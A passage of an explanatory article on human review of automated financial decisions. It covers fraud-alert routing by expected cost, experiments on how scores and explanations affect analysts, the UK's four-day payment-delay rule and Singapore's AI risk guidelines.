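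A low confidence score doesn't distinguish between these two problems. If a bank or insurer sends every uncertain case to a reviewer, the reviewer will probably make some of them worse. It might be better to choose cases by whether the reviewer can find out anything new. On the washing-machine claim, for example, the adjuster could phone the plumber who saw the stain.

Encouraging reviewers to evaluate AI recommendations critically may also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to do so. This may not work everywhere, since most overrides in the used-car experiment made the decision worse.

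### Testing what fraud analysts see

A fraud analyst may see the software's score and an explanation of it next to the payment details. Either could help the analyst find a suspicious detail sooner, or encourage them to agree without looking. To separate the effects of the score and the explanation, Jesus and colleagues compared fraud analysts' work when they saw only the data, when they also saw the score, and when they saw the data, score and explanation together (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021).

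One hypothesis was that analysts would agree with each other more often when they saw the score. More agreement might mean better decisions, but it could also mean that the analysts were all copying the same wrong score.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a follow-up that Amarasinghe and colleagues designed with three professional analysts who knew the reviewing system. They compared three established ways of generating explanations with an improvised method that they expected to do worse. The improvised method is a useful control because, if a poor explanation makes analysts agree with the score as readily as a good one, explanations may be persuading them without informing them. With only three analysts, however, one person's habits can strongly affect the results.

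A bank could run a similar test on its own staff, but it would need to weigh speed against accuracy. Suppose showing the score cuts a review from five minutes to three, but analysts miss one more $1,000 fraud in every 100 alerts. At $60 an hour, the bank saves $200 of analysts' time and loses $1,000 to fraud. The bank should also count the benefit to honest customers, who would get their payments released sooner.

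Both experiments are fairly old, and their explanations came from methods that estimate how much each piece of data contributed to the score. Language models can now write fluent explanations of why a payment looks suspicious, which may be easier to read but also more persuasive when they are wrong.

### Three alerts and one free analyst

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves and colleagues propose a way to choose which fraud alerts a bank's analysts see when they can't review them all. The method estimates how likely the model and each analyst are to get a particular alert wrong, and factors in the cost of each kind of mistake. It then assigns the alerts together to minimize total expected cost without exceeding anyone's capacity.

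In this invented example, an analyst has time to review only one of three held payments. Missing a fraud costs the full amount of the payment, and blocking an honest payment costs $100. The analyst misses 10% of frauds and blocks 10% of honest payments.

| Payment | Chance of fraud | Expected cost if software decides | Expected cost if the analyst decides | Saved by using the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
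| $300 | 50% | $50 | $20 | $30 |
| $5,000 | 4% | $96 | $30 | $66 |
| $8,000 | 30% | $70 | $247 | −$177 |

Releasing the $5,000 payment would cost $200 on average (4% of $5,000), and blocking it would cost $96 (96% of $100), so the software would block it. If the analyst decides, missed fraud costs an average of $20 and wrongful blocking about $10.

The analyst should therefore review the $5,000 payment. A rule based on uncertainty would have chosen the $300 payment, and a rule based on size would have chosen the $8,000 one. For the $8,000 payment, even a small chance that the analyst misses a fraud costs more than blocking the payment.

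The answer changes if blocking an honest payment does more harm. Suppose the $8,000 is a deposit on a house, and blocking it would cost an honest customer $1,000. The expected cost is then $700 if the software decides and $310 if the analyst does, so the analyst should decide. A bank that counts only its own losses may let software block such payments without human review.

With two analysts, the bank shouldn't simply give each alert to whoever handles it best. Suppose the first analyst would save $66 on a $5,000 payment and $30 on a $300 one, while the second would save $60 and $5. They save $71 in total if the first analyst takes the $5,000 payment and the second takes the $300 one, but $90 if they swap.

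Alves and colleagues used simulated analysts, so their experiments can't show how real ones would respond to this way of assigning work. A bank would also struggle to estimate its analysts' error rates, because it may never learn whether a payment they blocked was legitimate. And it can't collect a whole day's alerts before assigning them if each one is holding up a customer. It would have to assign them in small batches or keep some analysts free for later alerts.

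### How long a British bank may hold a payment

Since October 30, 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had up to four business days to investigate some suspicious payments. The rule is aimed at scams in which criminals trick people into sending them money. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, explains how firms should use it in its November 2024 guidance, *FG24/6*.

A bank may hold a payment this long only if it establishes, by the end of the next business day, reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). The extra time must be needed to question the customer or a relevant third party, so the bank can't hold the payment just because its analysts are busy. Even when these conditions are met, it may delay the payment no longer than necessary.

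Foot Anstey's *HM Treasury publishes final draft of payment delay legislation* explains that the four days run from when the bank receives the order. If an order arrives on a Friday and there are no public holidays, the bank has until the end of Monday to establish its grounds and until Thursday to finish investigating. An honest customer could wait six days.

A high fraud score alone probably doesn't justify delaying a payment. Before the rule took effect, the law firm Freshfields wrote that a bank would have to show it had taken reasonable steps to understand the payment's purpose, amount and destination. The proposed guidance gave examples of warning signs, such as a payment to a new recipient that doesn't fit the customer's usual habits. Software can check for these signs in seconds, so reaching the customer may well take up most of the delay.

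The rule allows but doesn't require banks to delay payments, as the FCA pointed out when it consulted on the guidance. A requirement to reimburse victims of these scams, which took effect in the same month as the rule, gives banks a financial reason to hold doubtful payments, while honest customers bear much of the inconvenience.

### Singapore's guidelines on AI risk

Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on AI risk on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions, so they cover an insurer's claims decisions as well as a bank's loans. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that institutions should meet some of the expectations from October 7, 2027 and the rest by October 7, 2028.

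The first deadline covers senior management's oversight and systems for managing risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The second covers staff capability and controls over an AI system from development to retirement. The November 2025 draft included human oversight of individual systems among those controls, according to *Singapore*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie. If the final version keeps that structure, institutions have until 2028 to meet the human oversight expectation.

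Rules for AI agents are less settled. In July 2026, MAS proposed a framework that could require more safety checks before AI agents in finance carry out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026). Those checks wouldn't necessarily involve a person. Tan reports that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful.

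Under the draft guidelines, institutions were also to rate the risk of each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* explains that reliance means the degree of human involvement or oversight. Adding an approval gate could therefore lower a system's risk rating, which could mean fewer controls. This makes sense if reviewers catch the software's mistakes. If they approve nearly everything within seconds, the rating will be too low, and the bank may skip the tests that would have exposed the problem. A supervisor could reduce this risk by asking what share of errors reviewers catch before accepting a lower rating.
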